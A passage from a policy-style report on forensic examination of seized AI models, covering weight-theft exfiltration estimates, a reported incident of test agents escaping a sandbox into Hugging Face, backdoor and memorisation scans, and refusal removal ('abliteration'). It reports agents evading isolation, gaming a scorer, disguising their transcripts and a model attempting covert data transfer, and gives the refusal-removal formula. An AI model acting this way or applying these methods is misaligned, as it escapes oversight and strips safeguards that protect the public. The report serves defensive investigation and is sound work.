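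Brown and colleagues estimate the length of such a theft for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. The thief has taken over the server that runs the model and hides the weights in its answers to accounts under the thief's control:

days = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If 200,000 accounts received text and one image a day, and a tenth of that data could hide weights, sending the full model would take about 118 days. Compressing it to 1/32 of its size would reduce that to less than four days. If the accounts received only text, sending the model would take about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days compressed.

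The evidence only partly supports the claim in Brown and colleagues' abstract that attackers could shrink a model by 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Their best result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, whose MMLU score fell from 56.5 to 54.9 at 1.15 bits per weight. The original used 16 bits per weight, so the reduction was about 14 times, below the claimed range. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits, although they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could be shrunk 160 times, based on how closely its weights could be rebuilt, but they did not fully evaluate the rebuilt model.

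Even so, investigators should be prepared to find heavily compressed weights. A 2-terabyte checkpoint takes up 125 gigabytes when compressed by a factor of 16, and 20 gigabytes when compressed by a factor of 100. Many models that people download legally are about 20 gigabytes, so a search for huge files could miss it. Investigators should look for the software that rebuilds the weights, which may be the only sign of what the file contains.

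If they find it, severe compression probably won't protect the thief from a direct comparison. For weights that follow a bell curve, the best possible compression to b bits per weight leaves a cosine with the original of

√(1 − 2^(−2b))

At 1.15 bits this is 0.89. Real software does somewhat worse, and the repair training changes the weights again, but the score should stay far above the roughly 0.0002 typical of large unrelated matrices. A file with too little information to identify the original weights would also be of little use for rebuilding the model.

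The watermark is less certain to survive. Brown and colleagues do not report testing it after their own compression. Repairing the 1.5-billion-parameter model also took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. An owner should add the watermark, since this takes almost no effort, but should also keep its reference copy and planted phrases.

### Whether investigators need new techniques

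These results are good, but one group of forensic researchers was more cautious. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, listed questions that could arise in criminal cases involving AI and judged whether existing techniques could answer them. They concluded that deciding whether a model is the result of theft needs new methods of analysis.

Their broad definition of theft covers any functionally identical copy of a proprietary model, including one made by distillation, which an examiner may find hard to tell from legitimate development. Copied files are a much easier case, which an examiner can settle with a hash match, an established technique. Comparing the model with the owner's reference copy should also settle most cases of ordinary quantisation or fine-tuning.

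Staeves and colleagues based their ratings on judgement and did not test any fingerprints. The difficulties they discuss in detail are analysing large datasets, tracing the effects of training, explaining a model's behaviour and detecting deepfakes, and none of these is a reason to doubt a direct comparison of weights.

Their caution is still justified for disguised copies. In published tests, researchers usually know where each model came from and choose how to alter it. A court needs to know how often an examiner makes mistakes when a skilled opponent has altered the model and the examiner does not know its origin. A blind test could estimate this. A second laboratory would receive the seized model, several unrelated models and some altered copies of the original, all without labels. Its mistakes on the unrelated models and altered copies would give the court a rough error rate for the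 method.

Staeves and colleagues also recommend starting with ordinary evidence, such as documents and version histories, and often leaving the model until last. In a theft case, the thief's conversion scripts, download records and messages may prove where a copy came from more simply than its weights. Comparing weights is most useful when those records are missing or the defendant claims to have trained the model independently. The examiner could then ask for the kind of training records that Upstage showed and check them against the seized copy.

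## Running a capable model in a test laboratory: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Comparing weights can show where a model came from, but an examiner has to run the model to find out what it can do. In July 2026 OpenAI ran two of its own models in a laboratory it regarded as isolated, and the models broke into Hugging Face. They were working as agents, meaning they could run commands and act on the results without a person approving each step.

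### The test and how it failed

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the company wanted to measure the most its models could do before deciding what safeguards they needed, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage.

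OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them all use an internal server that supplied it. Agents used this server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet through previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from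 their report. They state that, apart from removals the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Training had probably made the problem worse, because OpenAI found earlier cases in which agents earned credit for getting around a task's limits.

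The investigators disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI apparently never built that check, so the break-in was unnecessary even for cheating. The explanation from Wijk and colleagues is probably the better one, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recovered commands and logs.

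OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of the software server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act. Staff may have found the June alert less alarming because it came from a hacking test, where they expected hacking. An examiner testing a captured model's hacking ability could easily make the same mistake.

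### Whether the agents reached any weights

The agents apparently stole no model weights in the break-in, although Hugging Face stores private models for its customers. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, they accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one, and affected no customer-facing models. OpenAI's account of what they took includes four private code repositories, test files, and many passwords and keys, but no private weights.

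OpenAI's own weights may have been more exposed. On 19 July, agents in later test runs gained administrator control of part of the company's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's report does not say whether any of these would have given access to model weights.

It is also unclear what became of all the stolen data. Agents passed some of it through public pages on Hugging Face, kept some in an account with an outside storage service, and downloaded a 731-megabyte test file to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says it preserved and removed the public files on the storage service, but does not say what happened to the other copies. Strangers could have downloaded some of the data while it was public.

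By 23 July, OpenAI had also shut down the known work involving the research model's family and restricted access to the weights. It then found another, little-used checkpoint from the family and shut that down on 29 July. An agency that loads a seized model onto several machines could similarly overlook a copy unless its custody log lists every machine.

### Accidents at other laboratories

Other expert testers have had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, agents took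 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute have all had such accidents, a flawed software server at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation.

### What an examiner would not know

An examiner with a captured checkpoint would know much less about it than the people running these models, who had built them or tested such models professionally. OpenAI could search the research model's training records for the origins of its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to do this after serious incidents, and that the work could take weeks or months. Without the training records, the examiner cannot tell whether somebody trained the model to persist, to cooperate with other copies or to attack. The model may also produce no written reasoning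 that would give warning of an attack.

However, an examiner can avoid some of the conditions that caused trouble at OpenAI. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and gave them a shared server so they could install software. An examiner can run one copy for an hour on a machine that has no network connection and already has all the software installed.

In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. An examiner should include similar instructions unless the purpose is to see what the model does without them. The examiner should still isolate a captured model, because somebody may have trained it to ignore such instructions.

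### A ladder of examination

An examiner should start with the least dangerous method and stop as soon as it has answered the question.

| Method | What it can establish | Main dangers | Isolation | Staff | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static examination | Origin, architecture and changes to the weights | Malicious files, a leaked copy | One machine with no network | An examiner and a witness | A file tries to run code |
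| Offline run | Knowledge, refusals and planted phrases | Dangerous text, commands that somebody later runs | A locked room, no network and no tools | Two examiners, with a subject specialist on call | The agreed questions are finished, or an answer is too dangerous for the people present |
| Tool-connected run in simulation | Ability to carry out long tasks, effects of a backdoor | Escape, altered logs | A separate physical network that serves no other purpose | An operator, a security engineer and an observer with a power switch | Any action outside the assigned machines |
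| Tool-connected run with outside access | Behaviour towards real systems | Harm to strangers, copies of the weights leaving the laboratory | No reliable isolation is possible | Extra staff would not make it safe | Do not start |

#### Static examination

Static examination answers the main questions in most theft cases, such as whose model it is and whether the thief changed it. If every hash matches and the owner shares its own test results, examiners have little reason to run the seized copy.

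Examining a model's weights without running it cannot reliably show how it will behave. If someone has retrained the weights, comparing them with the originals can show which layers changed, but not whether the new version will help a user build a weapon.

#### Offline run

An offline run is enough to try an owner's planted phrases, or to check whether a thief has removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The examiner can also ask the seized copy the owner's earlier test questions and compare its answers with the original model's.

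A poor test result is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. The thief may have damaged the model by quantising it too heavily, or the examiner may be using the wrong chat template. Somebody could also have trained the model to perform badly until it receives a password.

The program that runs the model must not be able to execute code or commands in the model's answers. Many chat and coding programs can do this, so the examiner should remove the feature rather than rely on a setting to disable it. Nobody should copy a command from an answer into another computer, since that would let the model act outside the room. The answers should stay on an encrypted disk with the same protection as the weights.

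Before starting, the examiners should write down their questions and the reason for each. Otherwise, an interesting answer can lead to another question, and an inquiry into a theft can turn into a search for the most dangerous information the model can produce. They should get approval from someone outside the team before adding questions.

#### Tool-connected run in simulation

An investigator has to give a captured model tools to find out whether it could have carried out a particular attack by itself, or what a backdoor does once the model can act. For these tests, the laboratory can build a small imitation of the internet, with dummy websites, servers and passwords.

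The laboratory should keep the weights on one machine and the tools on another, connected by a link that carries only text. An agent that takes control of the tool machine then has no direct way to copy the weights. The laboratory should install all software beforehand and avoid any service that it also uses for other work. It should run one agent at a time unless it is studying how agents cooperate.

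A person should also confirm that each task is possible, since impossible tasks triggered much of the trouble at OpenAI. Investigators who want to see how the model reacts to an impossible task should test that separately, with a short time limit.

The model should not be able to change the record of what it does. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had disguised small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its scorers and monitors used. An examiner can reduce the risk by sending the logs to a separate recorder through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction.

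The observer needs a simple rule for stopping the run. Under OpenAI's new policy, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is too long to wait with a captured model. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 recovered actions on the busiest day of the attack, an average of about 160 every half hour. OpenAI has to consider the disruption to its research, but an examiner loses little by stopping first and investigating afterwards.

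The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told developers that they should always be able to halt AI agents immediately, according to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI*. In a small laboratory, a switch that cuts the power is enough, provided the logs are on another machine. The observer who controls the switch should not be responsible for completing the test. If the model does something unexpected, the run should resume only when someone outside the team is satisfied that the laboratory has found and fixed the cause.

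A successful attack in a simulation shows that the model has the ability. Good behaviour is less informative, because the model may recognise the simulation and act differently elsewhere.

### Whether an investigation ever needs outside access

A simulation can never include everything on the internet. A backdoor might activate only after a certain server sends a particular reply, and investigators might want to know whether that server still works. In an emergency, for example if other copies of the model are attacking hospitals, they may not have time to build a good simulation.

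Investigators can still get the information without connecting the model to the internet. They can contact the server with an ordinary program on a separate machine, record the reply and carry it into the simulation. If the model needs several replies, a person can inspect each request before sending it. Such checks would be too slow for a server that expects an answer within seconds, but investigators could imitate that server or seize it with a warrant. During an attack, they could learn what the model is doing more directly from the victims' system records than by running a new copy with internet access.

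A prosecutor in a theft case needs to prove who owns the weights, who took them and what that person did with them. Connecting the model to the internet does not help prove any of this, and it could alert the thief's accomplices.

It could also put the examiner in legal trouble. Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecutor might struggle to prove OpenAI intended the break-in. But an examiner who deliberately gave a captured hacking model internet access after July 2026 could hardly claim the danger was unforeseeable.

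Investigators should therefore not need to test a captured model outside a simulation. An intelligence service might want to use one against real targets, but that would be an operation rather than an examination and would need separate legal authority.

### Using AI tools to read the evidence

Examiners may also want to use a different AI model to read the evidence, because a seized server or a long simulation can produce more logs than a person can read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI to analyse them in hours instead of days. Its investigators first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes.

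This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. Confidentiality would matter even more in a case about stolen weights, because a hosted model's provider may be the victim, the victim's competitor or the suspect's employer, and the examiner's requests could reveal what the police have found. An open-weight model also makes the work easier to check, because the examiner can keep the exact model files for years and the defence can use them to repeat the analysis. A company may change or withdraw a hosted model before the trial.

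DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, recommends local models for similar reasons, though she still sees a place for commercial ones. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, advises investigators to test an open-weight model before they need it instead of hoping a provider will grant an exception. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models and Lee co-wrote the study he recommends, but Hugging Face's experience supports them both. A forensic laboratory could test its chosen model on an old case whose answers it already knows.

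Evidence can mislead an AI tool even when the tool runs locally. A language model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and it may confuse the two. A thief could leave a note in a log telling any AI that reads it to ignore certain files. Text can also mislead without anyone intending it to. Lee reports that Hugging Face's logs contained long agent monologues and test code that looked like malware. The company could not tell this code from real malware, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. An AI tool could similarly mistake a false statement in a monologue for fact and repeat it.

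Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of their analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". An examiner preparing evidence for a court should check such work more closely. The AI agent should have a read-only copy of the evidence and no ability to run commands, so that an instruction planted in the evidence can spoil the agent's report but can't alter the evidence itself. The agent should also cite the exact log entry for every finding.

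A person can then check a random sample. If 300 findings are all correct, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the tool's findings are wrong. The sample does not show how many events the tool missed. The examiner can estimate that by adding invented events to a copy of the logs and counting how many the tool finds. Running a second model from a different developer may reveal other omissions. The examiner should not use the seized model or a close relative as either tool, because they may share a backdoor that a trigger phrase in the evidence could activate.

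## Examining a model without its maker's help: the US government's tests of DeepSeek

When a model's owner refuses to cooperate, or nobody knows who made it, an examiner has to work from the files alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, works similarly with Chinese models. It downloads open-weight models and tests what they can do and how easily people can misuse them. These tests are a good guide to technical examination, but not to custody, because anyone may download the weights.

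### The DeepSeek tests and their successors

In September 2025, CAISI published results for three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1.

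The models differed more on safety. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, R1-0528 was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. In a simulation, diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

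CAISI had a political reason to find fault. The government's AI plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI dominates. Its later reports are less one-sided. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and none diverted the model from its task.

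CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models depended heavily on the test:

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
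| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

#### How CAISI ran the weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, using the settings Z.ai recommended. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. To check for mistakes in the set-up, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results.

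These details matter because a badly configured model looks less capable than it is. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. An examiner with a captured model may have no recommended prompt and no published scores to reproduce. In that case, the examiner's best option is to try several configurations and report the highest score. Running a well-known open-weight model on the same machines would at least show whether the equipment works.

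An examiner of a stolen model should not use cloud servers, as CAISI did, because that would put the model on another company's computers. Buying enough hardware could be expensive. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, a model of that size would need three servers with eight H200 processors each. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but the servers still have to keep the rest loaded.

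#### Comparing an unknown model with known ones

CAISI combines the results of many tests into a single score, using a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability a and each task a difficulty d, both in points, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A computer calculates the values of a and d that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

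An examiner who runs the same tasks could tell a court that a captured model is about as capable as a particular public one, which is easier to understand than a list of scores. But the single number can hide strong hacking ability in a model that is otherwise weak, so the examiner should also report results for each field separately.

The choice of tests also affects the result. DeepSeek's own tests made V4 Pro look about as capable as models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included tasks that are not public. Public tasks may have been in a model's training data, so a good score on them could partly reflect memorization.

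Even careful testers get different results for the same model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, put the score at 24%. An examiner should therefore not read much into a difference of two or three points.

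The joint report also shows why one attempt at a task is not enough. In ten attempts to take over a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack once. If its true success rate is 10%, an examiner who made only three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

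### Five questions about a seized model

A court or a victim may want to know more than what the model can do. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list methods for investigators who have the weights and the training records, such as comparing weights, probing internal activity and checking for backdoors. Some of these work poorly, or not at all, without the owner's reference copy.

| Question | Main method | With a reference copy | Without one |
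|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Capability tests | The owner's results may replace most tests | Works, but tends to underestimate |
| Has somebody removed its safeguards? | Refusal tests, weight comparison | Works | Works only for some kinds of removal |
| Did somebody alter it after the theft? | Weight comparison | Works | Fails |
| Does it have a backdoor? | Backdoor scans, probing of internal activity | Shows where to look for an added backdoor | Unreliable |
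| Does it contain secrets or personal data? | Tests for memorised text | Can show whether the thief added them | Works for text the examiner can guess |

Even if the maker is hostile, the examiner may find a reference copy elsewhere. A criminal group probably started from an open-weight model, in which case the examiner can compare the group's version with the public original to see what the group changed. The examiner has no reference copy for a model that a laboratory trained from scratch and never published.

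#### Signs that somebody removed the safeguards

A common way to remove refusals is called abliteration. Somebody runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, and records the numbers inside it. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, r, that is associated with refusing. The person scales r to length 1 and removes it from each matrix W that adds to the model's internal state:

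W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

With a reference copy, the examiner can subtract W from W′ and find the same direction in every layer, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. The method can also leave a trace that needs no reference copy. Multiplying the new matrix by rᵀ gives

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr)(rᵀW) = 0

so no altered matrix can add anything in that direction. An examiner can search for a direction that is close to zero in every layer and see whether similar, unaltered models have one too. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but it leaves no such pattern.

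Refusal tests alone cannot show whether someone has altered a captured model. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions but never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build an attack. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro its developer released refused no questions on safety grounds in an outside company's tests, so a captured model that refuses nothing may be unaltered.

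#### Memorised secrets and personal data

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, such as a password or a patient's record. A developer may have trained the model on private data, or the thief may have added stolen records later.

If investigators already know a secret, they can check whether the model has learned it. Suppose a company's door code has six digits. The investigators give the model the words that came before the code in the company's file and measure the probability it assigns to each of the million possible codes. If the real code ranks third, the chance of it ranking that high by luck is about three in a million. That figure assumes a model that hadn't learned the code would rank all the codes at random, which is wrong for a code like 123456, so the investigators should run the same test on unrelated models.

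For longer text, the examiner can compare how probable the passage is under two models:

score = log P_seized(text) − log P_unrelated(text)

A high score suggests that the seized model saw the passage in training, but the model could also be better at that kind of text in general. Similar passages written after its training ended make a useful control.

These tests find only what the examiner thinks to ask about. The examiner can give the model the start of a letter or database entry and see how it continues, but the model may invent a patient who looks just like a real one. If the model reproduces real records, every copy of the weights needs the same protection as the records.

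Memorised text could also help identify an unknown model's maker. When the AI company Cohere gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the beginning of a network command, the model sometimes completed it with the address of an Alibaba server. An examiner could try the same test on a captured model without connecting to any address it produces. A single address would be weak evidence, because it may also appear on public web pages.

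### Looking for a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that the usual safety training did not reliably remove them. An examiner looking for a backdoor in a seized model usually knows neither the trigger nor what it makes the model do.

Trying every trigger is impossible. If the tokenizer has 100,000 entries, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens, and testing a thousand a second would take over 30,000 years. Some scanners instead guess a suspicious answer y, such as a command that sends files to a stranger, and look for a trigger t that makes it much more likely across many ordinary prompts x:

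score(t) = average over x of [log P(y | x, t) − log P(y | x)]

With the weights, the software can calculate which changes to t would raise the score fastest, so it needs far fewer attempts. It will still miss the backdoor if the guess about y is wrong. It may also report a harmless phrase such as "repeat this command", which makes almost any model repeat the command.

Probing looks at the numbers inside the model rather than its answers. The examiner records these numbers, h, for normal and harmful behaviour, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart:

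score = w · h + b

Here w and b are values the classifier learns. Examples of the harmful behaviour are hard to obtain when nobody knows how to trigger it. The examiner can plant a backdoor in another model and train the classifier on that model, but the two models may represent the behaviour differently.

A reference copy makes a backdoor easier to find if the thief added it. The examiner can run both copies on the same prompts and study the answers that differ most. If an employee of the developer planted the backdoor before the theft, both copies contain it, so comparing them will not reveal it.

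#### The Qwen case

In October 2026, Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use outside tools, but then tried to send a short text to a server in Beijing, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

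Cohere competes with Alibaba, and critics said Cohere had steered the model by supplying the start of a command. That objection applies to the later test, but Cohere said the original attempt happened without such help. It published the records and a script for reproducing the behaviour. Several security companies then reproduced it, Colville writes, and each thought an accident more likely than a backdoor. One of them, Zenity Labs, looked for a trigger behind similar requests to an Alibaba server in Singapore and found no clear one. Alibaba may have stored files on its own servers during training, and the model could have learned to do the same.

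An accident is the better explanation on this evidence. A spy would gain little from a model that sends placeholder text at unpredictable moments. But without Alibaba's training records, outsiders can't rule out a trigger they failed to find. House Homeland Security Committee investigators similarly warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

The behaviour was also rare. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives a rate of fewer than one in 100,000 actions. If an examiner watches n actions and each has a probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is

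1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 actions, a test of 3,000 actions has about a 3% chance of showing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 actions, or five weeks for one agent that acts every ten seconds. A busy service would produce examples much sooner. Cohere calculated that 10 million actions a week could include as many as 100 attempts.

#### What a clean scan proves

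A scanner's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags. An examiner needs both, along with an estimate of how likely a backdoor was before the scan. If that estimate is q, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

q(1 − D) / [q(1 − D) + (1 − q)(1 − F)]

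A hypothetical scanner might detect 90% of backdoors and raise false alarms on 5% of clean models. If one in a hundred models like the seized one has a backdoor, a clean scan reduces the probability from 1% to about 0.1%. If the model was captured from a group that had good reason to plant a backdoor, the starting estimate might be 30%, and a clean scan would reduce it to about 4%. An alarm would raise the probability to 89% in the second case but only 15% in the first, where most alarms would be false.

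Those figures hold only if the scanner works as well on the seized model as it did in its developers' tests. Researchers usually measure detection on backdoors they planted themselves, often with short triggers and obvious effects. A real backdoor may be triggered by a date, a reply from a server or several steps in a long task. If the scanner cannot detect that kind of backdoor, a clean result is no evidence that the model lacks one. An attacker can also test a backdoor against public scanners and keep changing it until none of them detects it.

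When a scan finds nothing, the examiner should therefore report that result, which triggers and effects the scan covered, and how well the scanner did on similar models with known backdoors. The examiner should not conclude that there is no backdoor, and whoever runs the model next should treat it as if it had one.

### When the examination creates a new danger

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without their outside filters, but it left the refusals in every model's weights. It describes its misuse results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound, because people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. People often do so, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under the word "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed.

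To measure what a thief could get from a stolen model, an examiner might have to remove its refusals too. This would create a checkpoint more dangerous than the one the police seized. Removing the refusals is often unnecessary. GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks, so removing its refusals would have added little to the hacking results. But if a model refuses every question about dangerous viruses, its refusals could hide considerable knowledge.

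If removal is necessary, the examiner can do it temporarily while the model runs. The software subtracts the refusal direction from the model's internal state h at each step:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

This leaves no altered weight files. The direction r may be only 16 kilobytes, so it is easy to copy by accident, and the laboratory should delete it after the test. If the examiner saves an altered checkpoint, it needs its own hash and custody log entry, and should never be stored in the same folder as the working copy.

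Measuring the worst a model could do can also mean adding abilities to it. Moonshot AI says it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A determined user might recover some of the difference with more training. An examiner who did the same to a seized model would make it better at hacking than the thief's copy, and the result would be of little use in assessing the theft.

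#### Dangerous answers

The model's answers can be a hazard even if nobody changes the weights. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. When a prompt then told the model to abandon all caution and suggest a use for its new freedom, it offered a guide to building a nuclear weapon and a plan for a biological attack. Mindgard also reported that the model produced recipes for chemical weapons, including sarin. An open-ended prompt like that is a poor way to examine a seized model, because the examiner cannot predict what the answer will contain.

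CAISI's biology test measures whether the model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. It can therefore overstate the danger, since a detailed recipe may not work. But the test is safer in one respect, because it doesn't confirm which recipes work. Confirming them would require a specialist and perhaps a laboratory experiment.

For most purposes, a court needs the score and a description of the method. To limit how many people read the answers, software can grade them and a specialist can check a small sample. A defence expert who challenges the result should have access to the full answers. Even the scores may need protection while other copies of the model remain unrecovered, because whoever has them could learn from the scores what to use the model for.

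### How much to test

The case for full testing is that the victim and the government need to know what the stolen model can do. If it can find flaws in hospital software, the hospitals need a warning before somebody uses it. A thief may have retrained the model, which would make the owner's old safety results unreliable. If the examiner runs only a simple test, a low score could reassure people who ought to be worried.

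But every extra test takes time, produces more sensitive text and creates another opportunity for harm. A prosecutor seldom needs to prove how good the model is at making weapons to prove who stole it. Staeves and colleagues recommend examining the model last. Even full testing cannot establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a better prompt or more training may reveal some that the tests missed.

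The decision should depend mainly on whether other copies are likely to exist. If the police have the only stolen copy and will destroy it, its full capabilities matter little outside the laboratory. If the thief sold copies or left the weights on a public server, the government has good reason to find out what the model can do. If someone has altered the weights, or there is no owner to ask, testing should focus on the abilities that would change what the government does next.

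The examiner's written reason for each test should name a decision that the result could affect. For example, a high hacking score might lead the agency to warn software companies. If the agency would warn them whatever the score, it should do so immediately and skip the test. A police laboratory should leave tests of weapons knowledge to a government body that has the specialists and secure rooms for them, and ask that body to answer a specific question rather than send the full transcripts.

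## Evidence that is itself dangerous: the 2001 anthrax investigation

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The investigators faced much the same problem as police who had seized a frontier AI model would. Their main evidence was dangerous, only a few laboratories could examine it, and the letters might have come from one of those laboratories.

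The case has two main public accounts. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's evidence against its chief suspect, an Army scientist. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, assesses the science but not anyone's guilt.

### Sending the evidence to outside laboratories

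In 2001 the FBI had no laboratory that could safely handle live anthrax. It relied on 29 government, university and commercial laboratories, and above all on the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. The Army institute had worked for the FBI since 1998, and its scientists were among the first to examine the powder.

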